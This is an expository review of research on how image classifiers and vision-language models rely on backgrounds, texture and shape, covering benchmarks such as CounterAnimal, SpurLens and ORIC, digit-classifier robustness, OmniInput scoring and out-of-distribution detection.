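The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but one had more than twice the background gap of the other. Comparing accuracy on the original and mixed-random photographs would not have shown this difference, because both networks lost about 20 points. The network trained on 1,000 classes had already lost 13.9 of those points on mixed-same images, whose backgrounds still matched the class. Rough edges and other effects of pasting probably explain much of that loss.

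The gap slightly understates how much a wrong background lowers accuracy, because some random backgrounds come from the right class by chance. If this happens one time in nine, a wrong background lowers the second network's accuracy by about 16 points.

For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers also found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, since they could try many backgrounds on each object. They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the images correctly. But they counted every image that the network labelled correctly in the original and incorrectly in the mixed-random version, so some of these errors must come from the pasting.

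Training on mixed-random images almost closed the gap, but the classifiers lost some accuracy on the originals. Training on 1,000 classes also helped, though the researchers could not explain why. Using more images or narrower classes made little difference in their experiments.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found much less use of the background by a different measure. They covered the object with a white patch and tested whether 32 networks could still pick the right class from all 1,000 in ImageNet. This is harder than naming a broad category, since water may be enough to suggest a fish but rarely identifies the species. In the seven networks for which they listed scores, accuracy fell from 74.3–87.4 per cent to 0.89–5.88 per cent.

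Both studies found that more accurate networks were better at classifying images that showed only the background, yet lost less accuracy when the backgrounds changed. These findings are compatible because the score on background-only images measures how well a network can use the background, while the background gap measures how much the background affects its answers when the object is also present.

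### Animals in unusual places

Pasted images look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected real photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For example, polar bears are on snow in the easy group and on grass in the hard group.

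The main targets were CLIP models, which learn from captioned images on the web. They classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of an ice bear" and choosing the closest match. One model correctly labelled 97.62 per cent of the polar bears on snow, but only 70.91 per cent of those on grass.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
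| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Larger CLIP models generally lost less accuracy, as did models trained on carefully filtered images. Adding more unfiltered images didn't reliably help.

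The first row exaggerates the problem, because Wang and colleagues used that model to build the dataset. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, then used the backgrounds on which the model scored highest and lowest. Some of the 30-point drop therefore comes from this selection. The other rows are more informative, since those models weren't used to select the animals or backgrounds.

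Wang and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP on these photographs, but they had chosen the photographs by deliberately looking for cues that mislead CLIP. Photographs chosen to mislead an ImageNet network might have given the opposite result.

### Are the hard photographs hard because of the background?

A bird in a tree may be further away than a bird in the sky, or partly hidden by branches. Accuracy could fall for these reasons even if the model ignored the background.

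Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If the background caused the whole difference between the easy and hard groups, their scores should have become equal. For a large CLIP model, the difference fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background therefore seems to explain less than half of it, and even that may be an overestimate, because the program also enlarged the cut-out animals. The researchers used the correct label to choose among the cut-outs, but the difference was similar, 8.8 points, when they did not.

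The same CLIP model labelled 91.9 per cent of the mixed-random images in ImageNet-9 correctly. Removing the background raised this to 95.2 per cent, so misleading backgrounds now lower its accuracy very little on this 2020 test. That robustness did not carry over to the background images of ImageNet-D, a harder benchmark, where it got 17.6 per cent right with the background and 60.4 per cent without it, using the version that needs no labels.

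Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at individual errors by a CLIP model. They divided each image into groups of similar patches, blocked the model from using each group in turn, and measured how much this weakened the image's match with the label the model had chosen. They called an error background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal.

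The model mislabelled 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26 per cent of those on hard ones. These errors affected about 2.0 per cent of the easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of the hard ones, so they account for 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. The model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, far more often.

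This method probably misses some background use, though. Suppose a model recognises polar bears partly by the snow. When the bear is on grass, the model relies on its face and predicts another kind of bear. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as an error about the animal, although the missing snow contributed to it. Their method is better at detecting errors caused by a misleading background than errors caused by the lack of a helpful one.

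They also built a new test, COVAR, in which an image-editing model put objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of setting. Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the class. COVAR has no equivalent of the mixed-same images, so some of the drop may come from the editing.

Making the object smaller increased background use in all 18 models compared. For one small CLIP model, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 23.6 to 50.7 per cent. When the object is smaller, the model gets less information about it, and the background fills more of the image.

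Despite these doubts, researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal's results as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into a planted-cue test by training on photographs in which each animal has its own background, then testing mostly with the backgrounds exchanged. This test shows what a model learns when the background perfectly predicts the animal, not how the model used backgrounds before that training.

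### Models that answer questions about images

Newer vision-language models can answer questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" Their answer may be no because the setting is unusual, or yes because the image shows a street.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error. They used GPT-4 to list things that often appear near each object, and a detection program to rank photographs by how clearly each of those things appeared. They then compared the tested model's answers for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. The figures below are for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

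| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | False sighting, cue present | False sighting, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

For each object, *SpurLens* reports the cue with the largest effect out of up to 32 candidates, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Objects in unusual settings may also be harder to see. The false sightings are stronger evidence, because those photographs don't contain the object. Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, or even naming the cue, didn't remove the problem.

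*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which the scene suggests the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false sightings and is 100 when every answer is right. GPT-5 scored 78.61 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.55. Training the smaller model on 600 similar questions raised its score to 82.79.

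In a preliminary test, the researchers used the same photographs but asked about different objects. GPT-5 scored 100 when the objects fitted the scene and about 61 when the scene was misleading. The researchers attributed the drop entirely to context because the images were identical. But a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field can be much harder to see than a bat in a player's hands, so visibility may explain some of the drop.

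### Texture or shape?

Researchers also debate which features of an object convolutional networks use. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified the image as the object that supplied the texture, while people usually chose the one that supplied the shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

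Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the experiment. The texture often contained pieces of the other object's outline. It also filled the background, so it covered much more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

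They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the score on unaltered images.

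| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The networks depended most on local shape. Better training reduced this dependence, and CLIP's results were close to those of the 20 people in the study.

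But the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. This biases the comparison towards the conclusion that shape matters more. Still, the researchers got similar patterns with a blur that removes more texture, and networks did better with only shape left than with only texture.

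The answer also depends on the task, since networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Burgert and colleagues altered whole images, so their results don't separate the object from its background. But their second criticism matters for background research, because the apparent preference for texture may have come partly from filling the background with texture.

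### When a background is fair evidence

If a blurred grey shape is floating on a lake, it makes sense to guess a bird or a boat rather than a sheep. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use the background this way, especially when the object is unclear. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people found objects harder to recognise in unexpected settings.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much the scene should count. The odds that an object is present are

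odds after looking = odds from the scene × R

where R is how many times more likely the visible details are if the object is there than if it isn't. Suppose four out of five photographs of baseball fields contain a ball. The odds from the scene are then 4 to 1. If the image is too blurred to show a ball either way, R is 1, and "yes" is a reasonable answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the image is sharp and shows no ball, R might be 1/100. The odds fall to 1 to 25, so the answer should be "no".

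The odds that an office contains a train might be 1 to 10,000, judging from the scene alone. But a clear view of a train could be a million times more likely if there is a train than if there isn't, which makes the final odds 100 to 1 in favour. A classifier makes a mistake if it lets the scene outweigh an object that is plainly visible.

This standard makes the test results harder to interpret. *ORIC* contains only questions for which the scene is misleading, so even a perfect reasoner would do worse on them than on ordinary questions whenever the object was unclear. The scene should hardly matter when an object is large and clear. Yet GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the large objects in *ORIC*, but 94 per cent in an ordinary test. Its score for small objects fell by about the same amount, from 78 to 68 per cent. This suggests that GPT-5 sometimes relies too much on the scene, although a large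 object can still be partly hidden.

The background can also become less reliable when the photographs come from a different source. A model that learned from web photographs how likely a polar bear is against each background would have the wrong odds for zoo pictures, where polar bears often stand on concrete or grass. It would make more mistakes on zoo pictures even if it had weighed the evidence correctly for web photographs.

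### What carries over to digits

The mixed-same images are a good model for digit experiments. To measure how many errors come from the editing itself, researchers need a similar edit that keeps the suspected cue consistent with the correct label.

The background gap can't be measured on MNIST. Cutting out a 0 and filling the hole with black would leave a black square, the same as for a 1, so pasting a 1 onto the background of a 0 would change nothing. Leaving the hole visible wouldn't help, because the hole would have the shape of the digit.

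Shuffling pieces of the image would work better, because it changes the shape of a digit but keeps the same amount of ink. A network that used only total darkness would give the same answers after the shuffle. If a network's accuracy fell sharply, it must have been using the arrangement of the ink. If accuracy stayed high, the result would be less clear, especially for the small network of Liu and colleagues, which could still recognise short pieces of stroke.

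The two kinds of background also predict the class for different reasons. Snow appears with polar bears because of where they live, and a photographer can photograph a bear on grass without changing the bear. The dark area around a 1 is large because the digit's own stroke is short and narrow.

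## Does high test accuracy show that a network understands digits?

Test accuracy is an average over images from one source. If D is the process that produces the labelled images, the accuracy of a classifier f is

A(f) = P(f(x) = y), for (x, y) drawn from D

A test set gives an estimate of this probability. ResNet-18 made no errors on the 2,115 MNIST test images of 0s and 1s, so its true error rate on images from that source is probably below about 0.14 per cent. The estimate applies only to the kinds of image that D produces.

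Two classifiers can agree on every MNIST digit but disagree on almost all other possible images. Every MNIST image has at least 384 black pixels, because the makers left a blank border around the digit. For any classifier f that tells 0s from 1s, we can build a second classifier, g, that gives the same answer as f if an image has at least 384 black pixels and the opposite answer if it has fewer. f and g give the same answers on all images prepared like MNIST, so no test on such images can distinguish them. But fewer than one in 10⁶⁹⁰ possible images has that many black pixels, and f and g disagree on all the others.

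Training can produce milder cases than g, which nobody would build on purpose. Hosseini and colleagues trained three networks in different ways. All three labelled 99.5 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, but their accuracy on inverted digits ranged from 0 to 99.5 per cent.

### Three demands

Liu and colleagues wrote that their small network does not understand the structure of the digits, but they didn't say what understanding would involve. Notation from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) can make part of this idea testable. They use O(x) for the label that people would give to image x, which is either a digit or ⊥, a "garbage class" for images that people would not call a digit.

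Suppose that f labels the image x correctly, and that x′ is a changed version of it.

| Demand | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label when the digit stays the same | If O(x′) = O(x), then f(x′) = f(x) | A 1 on a slightly lighter background |
| Change the label when the digit changes | If O(x′) is another digit, then f(x′) = O(x′) | A 4 that becomes a 9 when someone closes its top |
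| Decline images that are not digits | If O(x′) = ⊥, then f gives no digit | Static, or an empty box on a form |

A lookup table with the right answer for all 256⁷⁸⁴ images would also meet these demands, yet some people would deny that it understands anything. Still, anyone who knows the digits can do all three things, so a network that fails at one of them does not fully know the digits.

Most experiments on digit classifiers concern the first demand, and the results depend on how the image is changed. The ordinary network in *MNIST-C* labelled 97.3 per cent of lightened digits correctly but only 56.3 per cent of digits moved off centre. On *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark of photographs with six kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, the best models match or outperform the best human observers.

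The evidence on the two networks in the first paper by Liu and colleagues bears almost entirely on the third demand, because the samples contained no recognisable digits and so show only how the networks respond to images that are not digits. It hardly tests whether a network would keep its label for a real digit when the background changes, or change its label when a 0 becomes a 1.

### Noticing that the digit has changed

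Researchers have usually worried that a network will change its label when someone alters a few pixels so slightly that people still see the same digit. Tramèr and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the alteration makes people see a different digit but the network keeps its original label.

The two failures are connected. To protect a network against small changes, engineers train it to give the same answer for every change up to some size ε. Size can mean the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any single pixel, but neither measure matches what people see. Take a 1 that is a vertical bar, 20 pixels tall and 4 wide. Moving it sideways by its own width alters 160 pixels and leaves it a 1, while adding a top bar that makes it a 7 might alter only 30.

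Training with ε below 30 pixels gives no protection when the 1 moves, but with ε at 160, the network must still label the image "1" after the top bar appears. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

The researchers tested the idea on 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied over some of the differing pixels. A second version changed no pixel by more than a set limit, either 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit.

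When the program could alter pixels freely, it succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits and altered about 26 pixels on average. With a limit of 0.4, it succeeded on 37, whereas 88 per cent of the hand-made images worked. The table shows how often the networks agreed with people about the new digit. All four networks agreed with people on 99 per cent of unaltered digits.

| Network | About 26 pixels altered | Each pixel altered by up to 0.3 | Each pixel altered by up to 0.4 |
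|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained to resist changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Schott and colleagues built ABS and Binary-ABS in 2018. ABS learns a separate model of what images of each digit look like, then chooses the digit whose model best fits the input image. Binary-ABS first makes every pixel black or white.

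The percentages are consistent with samples of 55, 21 and 37 images, so small differences between networks mean little. But the ordinary network did better than every protected one in all three columns. Agreement with people fell as the researchers trained networks to resist larger changes.

When changes to about 3 per cent of the pixels made people see a new digit, an ordinary ten-digit network chose that digit 80 per cent of the time. This is also some of the best evidence that the network uses shape. A rule based on total brightness could hardly have matched this result, since it gets only 22 per cent of ordinary digits right.

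A mathematical proof guaranteed that, for at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter one network's correct answer. On the 100 images the program made with that limit, this network gave the original label 96 times but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the change made people see a different digit.

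To explain how a network this insensitive can still classify MNIST well, Tramèr and colleagues point to cues that are more reliable in the dataset than in handwriting generally. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects this count, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6. A network that relied on the count would therefore look very robust to such changes, but it could still give the original label after a digit was redrawn as a different one.

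This count is another measure of the amount of ink. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that centring and cleaning the digits in MNIST made such cues stronger. Adding small shifts and rotations to the training images improved agreement with people, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the unprotected network.

### Scoring a classifier over every possible image

OmniInput, the method with which Liu and colleagues followed up their first paper, puts a number on the third demand. Precision is the average human rating of the sampled images labelled "1", weighted by the output distribution ρ(z). Recall is the share of all possible 1s that the network labels "1". With r(z) for the average rating at logit z and λ for the lowest logit that counts as a "1", it is

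recall(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / N

The sum runs over logits of at least λ. N is the number of images in the whole input space that people would call a 1. Nobody knows N, but it is the same for every network, so the numerator is enough to rank the networks.

The weights can overwhelm the ratings. Suppose that 90 per cent of the images in the top range of logits are good 1s. The range below it has no good images but contains 1,000 times as many images. The precision for both ranges together is

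(0.9 × 1 + 0 × 1,000) / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0009

Raising λ just enough to exclude the lower range increases precision to 0.9. A factor of 1,000 is also tiny for this input space, where reported counts differ by factors such as e²⁰⁰⁰. It therefore makes sense to compare many thresholds, as Liu and colleagues do with a precision–recall curve.

Noisy versions of a single 1 vastly outnumber all the clean 1s, so recall mainly measures whether a network accepts noisy 1s, and variation in handwriting barely affects it. Consistent with this, a ResNet trained with added noise had fairly high recall, while a generative network trained only on 1s had good precision but low recall. The generative network's samples were varied 1s with little noise.

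Liu and colleagues also applied the method to text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 91 per cent accuracy. For the method, the inputs were all possible sequences of 66 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and all possible sequences of 10. The sequences with strongly positive outputs were not sentences. One 10-token sequence began "brave searing vivid" and later included "uploaded" and "loyalists". Liu and colleagues concluded that the model relies mostly on positive keywords and does not understand grammar.

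The samples show that keywords are enough for a confident "positive" label. They are weaker evidence about how the model classifies real reviews, because random words with a few keywords vastly outnumber grammatical sentences, just as partly black static outnumbers digits. A model that used both keywords and grammar could produce the same samples. Adding "not" to real reviews and checking whether the label changes would be a more direct test.

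Their image results beyond MNIST were similar. A ResNet that told aeroplanes from cars with 93.34 per cent accuracy had a precision near zero, although some of its samples seemed to contain shapes. A network they trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes was 88 per cent accurate, but it gave large numbers of unrecognisable images the same near-certain outputs as real photographs.

### Who rates the images, and how much does each one count?

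Three people who rated the same samples agreed about the small network with the black backgrounds, because none of its images looked like a digit. They disagreed to varying degrees about the other networks. The fully connected network was hard to rate because its high-logit images were 0s with light and dark swapped. A rater who sees the bright middle as a thick 1 will give credit, but one who sees an inverted 0 may give none.

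Such disagreements can change which of two good networks ranks higher, but they can't make a network whose ratings are all zero look good. More ratings would help only a little, since the curve for the fully connected network stabilized after 40 or 50 images per range.

Liu and colleagues also considered using an automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, instead of human judges. It uses a separate trained network to compare sampled images with real ones, and a lower score is better. The small network's black-background images scored between 346 and 365, while the noise-trained ResNet's samples, which people recognised as 1s, scored between 360 and 376. The score therefore favoured the images that weren't digits, probably because the network used to compute it was also working far outside its training data.

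Counting every possible image equally matters more than the raters do. Liu and colleagues borrow this weighting from physics and defend it as a way to avoid the biases of people who assemble test sets. But equal weighting is a strong choice too, because it makes the result depend almost entirely on static, which no camera or scanner is likely to produce. Test accuracy, at the other extreme, gives static no weight.

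The same group has since narrowed the range of inputs. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models using only texts to which a model assigns fairly high probability because, according to the paper, most possible sequences are random tokens and not useful for analysis. The method can also exclude the most probable texts, since they tend to be meaningless repetition. Every text within the chosen range still counts equally.

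The 2025 version of OmniInput, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, describes its input space as "internet-scale data". In it, Liu and colleagues evaluate the language models GPT2, OLMo and DistilBERT along with vision models. For a digit classifier, the comparable step would be to weight images by how often a form reader receives them.

### Did anyone ask the network to reject noise?

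A network trained to tell 0 from 1 can give only two answers, and one of them was correct for every training image. Its output estimates the probability that an image is a 1, given that it is either a 0 or a 1. An image of static is neither, so the network's output for it can't be right or wrong.

A confident answer to static can even be correct in this conditional sense. Imagine a world in which each pixel has ink independently, with a probability of 25 per cent in a 0 and 10 per cent in a 1. Black-and-white static has ink in about 392 of its 784 pixels. If the two digits are equally common, the exact logit for "1" is

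392 × ln(0.10/0.25) + 392 × ln(0.90/0.75) ≈ −288

If pixels were independent, static would be extremely improbable as a 0 and even more improbable as a 1. A perfect classifier would then be far more confident about static than the small network, whose logit for it is around −55. Pixels in real digits are not independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the network's logit. But it shows that a classifier can be very confident about static even if it captures every difference between 0s and 1s.

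*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of an ICML position paper, argues more generally that uncertainty about an image's label is different from unfamiliarity with the image. Many programs try to detect unfamiliar images from a classifier's uncertainty, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, the label of a sloppy digit halfway between 4 and 9 is uncertain even though the image is familiar.

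In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers then used its internal features to separate those images from pictures of dogs. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing, because the training task did not require a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Another experiment tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, methods based on the models' outputs also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

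Adding an "anything else" class does not reliably teach a network to reject unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with digits, where adding a class for fooling images never stopped new ones from fooling the network.

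Another remedy, called outlier exposure, teaches the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It adds a second term to the training loss:

L = (loss on labelled images) + α · (loss on outliers, with every class equally likely as the target)

This improved detection of new classes in most tests. But the network became worse at recognising familiar objects in altered images, where its accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent. Training a digit classifier to reject anything unusual could similarly make it reject a clear 1 on grey paper.

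The reply is that deployed systems have no control over their inputs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that operators therefore need to know whether an input belongs with the training data, since a system can behave unpredictably when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues call their small network a bad model for the same reason.

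These positions are closer than they look. Li and colleagues accept that some applications need to check whether an input is a digit, but they deny that an ordinary classifier can do this. A form reader could use a separate rule to reject boxes with almost no ink, so the classifier would never receive an empty one. On this view, the system as a whole should reject inputs that aren't digits, and the small network's answers to static are a reason not to deploy it alone.

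A network's answers to static are a poor reason to say that it doesn't understand digits. A child who knows what a 0 is can tell that static isn't one, but the child has also seen thousands of things that are not digits and can say "neither". If we showed someone only 0s and 1s, gave them two buttons and then displayed static, we would learn very little about what they knew from the button they pressed.

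### Classifiers that model the whole image

*OMNIINPUT* suggests combining classification with the goal of generative models, which is to learn p(x), or how common each image is. Liu and colleagues speculate that a perfect classifier and a perfect generative model would be the same.

The results from their generative network partly support this. It ranked MNIST 1s above the characters in EMNIST with a score of 99.87 out of 100, compared with 79.42 for the small network. On QMNIST, a set of digits from the same original source as MNIST, all the networks scored between 13 and 17. QMNIST includes real 1s, and the test apparently counted these as wrong answers, so a perfect detector of 1s would also have scored poorly.

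A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each label given the image:

P(y | x) = p(x | y)P(y) / Σ p(x | y′)P(y′)

ABS, an early neural network that classified digits by modelling whole images, did worse than an ordinary ResNet-18 on the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Modelling whole images therefore did not enable it to recognise when a digit had changed as a person would.

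Later work gives more hope that classifiers can avoid shortcuts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it, uses the model to estimate that noise once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest error. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat.

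| Test | Ordinary: usual images | Ordinary: hard images | Generative: usual images | Generative: hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

For Camelyon, the hard images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. In the other rows, the hard score is the classifier's score on its worst group, such as birds on the wrong background. The comments are text, so a language model was used for them instead of a diffusion model.

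They attribute the difference to the training objective. Once an ordinary network can label an image by its background, it learns little more from it, but a generative model has to account for the bird as well as the water, so it keeps learning. When the researchers measured this on the comments, the training signal from typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary network but rose slightly in the generative one. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference.

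The generative method has drawbacks. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell by almost 11 points. In a simplified problem with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time and many noisy features, the generative method ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, but it did worse than the ordinary method on both typical and hard cases when the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable. Li and colleagues also say that running these classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation, since each image needs many passes through the model for every class.

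A generative classifier doesn't automatically reject static either. Bayes' rule compares the classes with each other, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if the image is very unlikely under every class. The program would have to check p(x) and reject images for which it is low.

A rule that rejects improbable images can fail on blank ones. In the independent-pixel model of 1s, with a 10 per cent chance of ink at each pixel, a typical image has about 78 inked pixels, but the single most probable image is completely black. That image is 9⁷⁸, or about 10⁷⁴, times as probable as any particular image with 78 inked pixels, so the rule would accept it before accepting any actual 1.

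Trained models have similar problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a generative model of ImageNet features that became better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers made it fit the familiar ones less well. Detecting an unfamiliar image requires comparing its probability under some other source with its probability under the training data, and p(x) gives only the second. Estimating the first requires some idea of what the other images will be, such as the smudges, crossings-out and blank boxes that a form reader will have to process.
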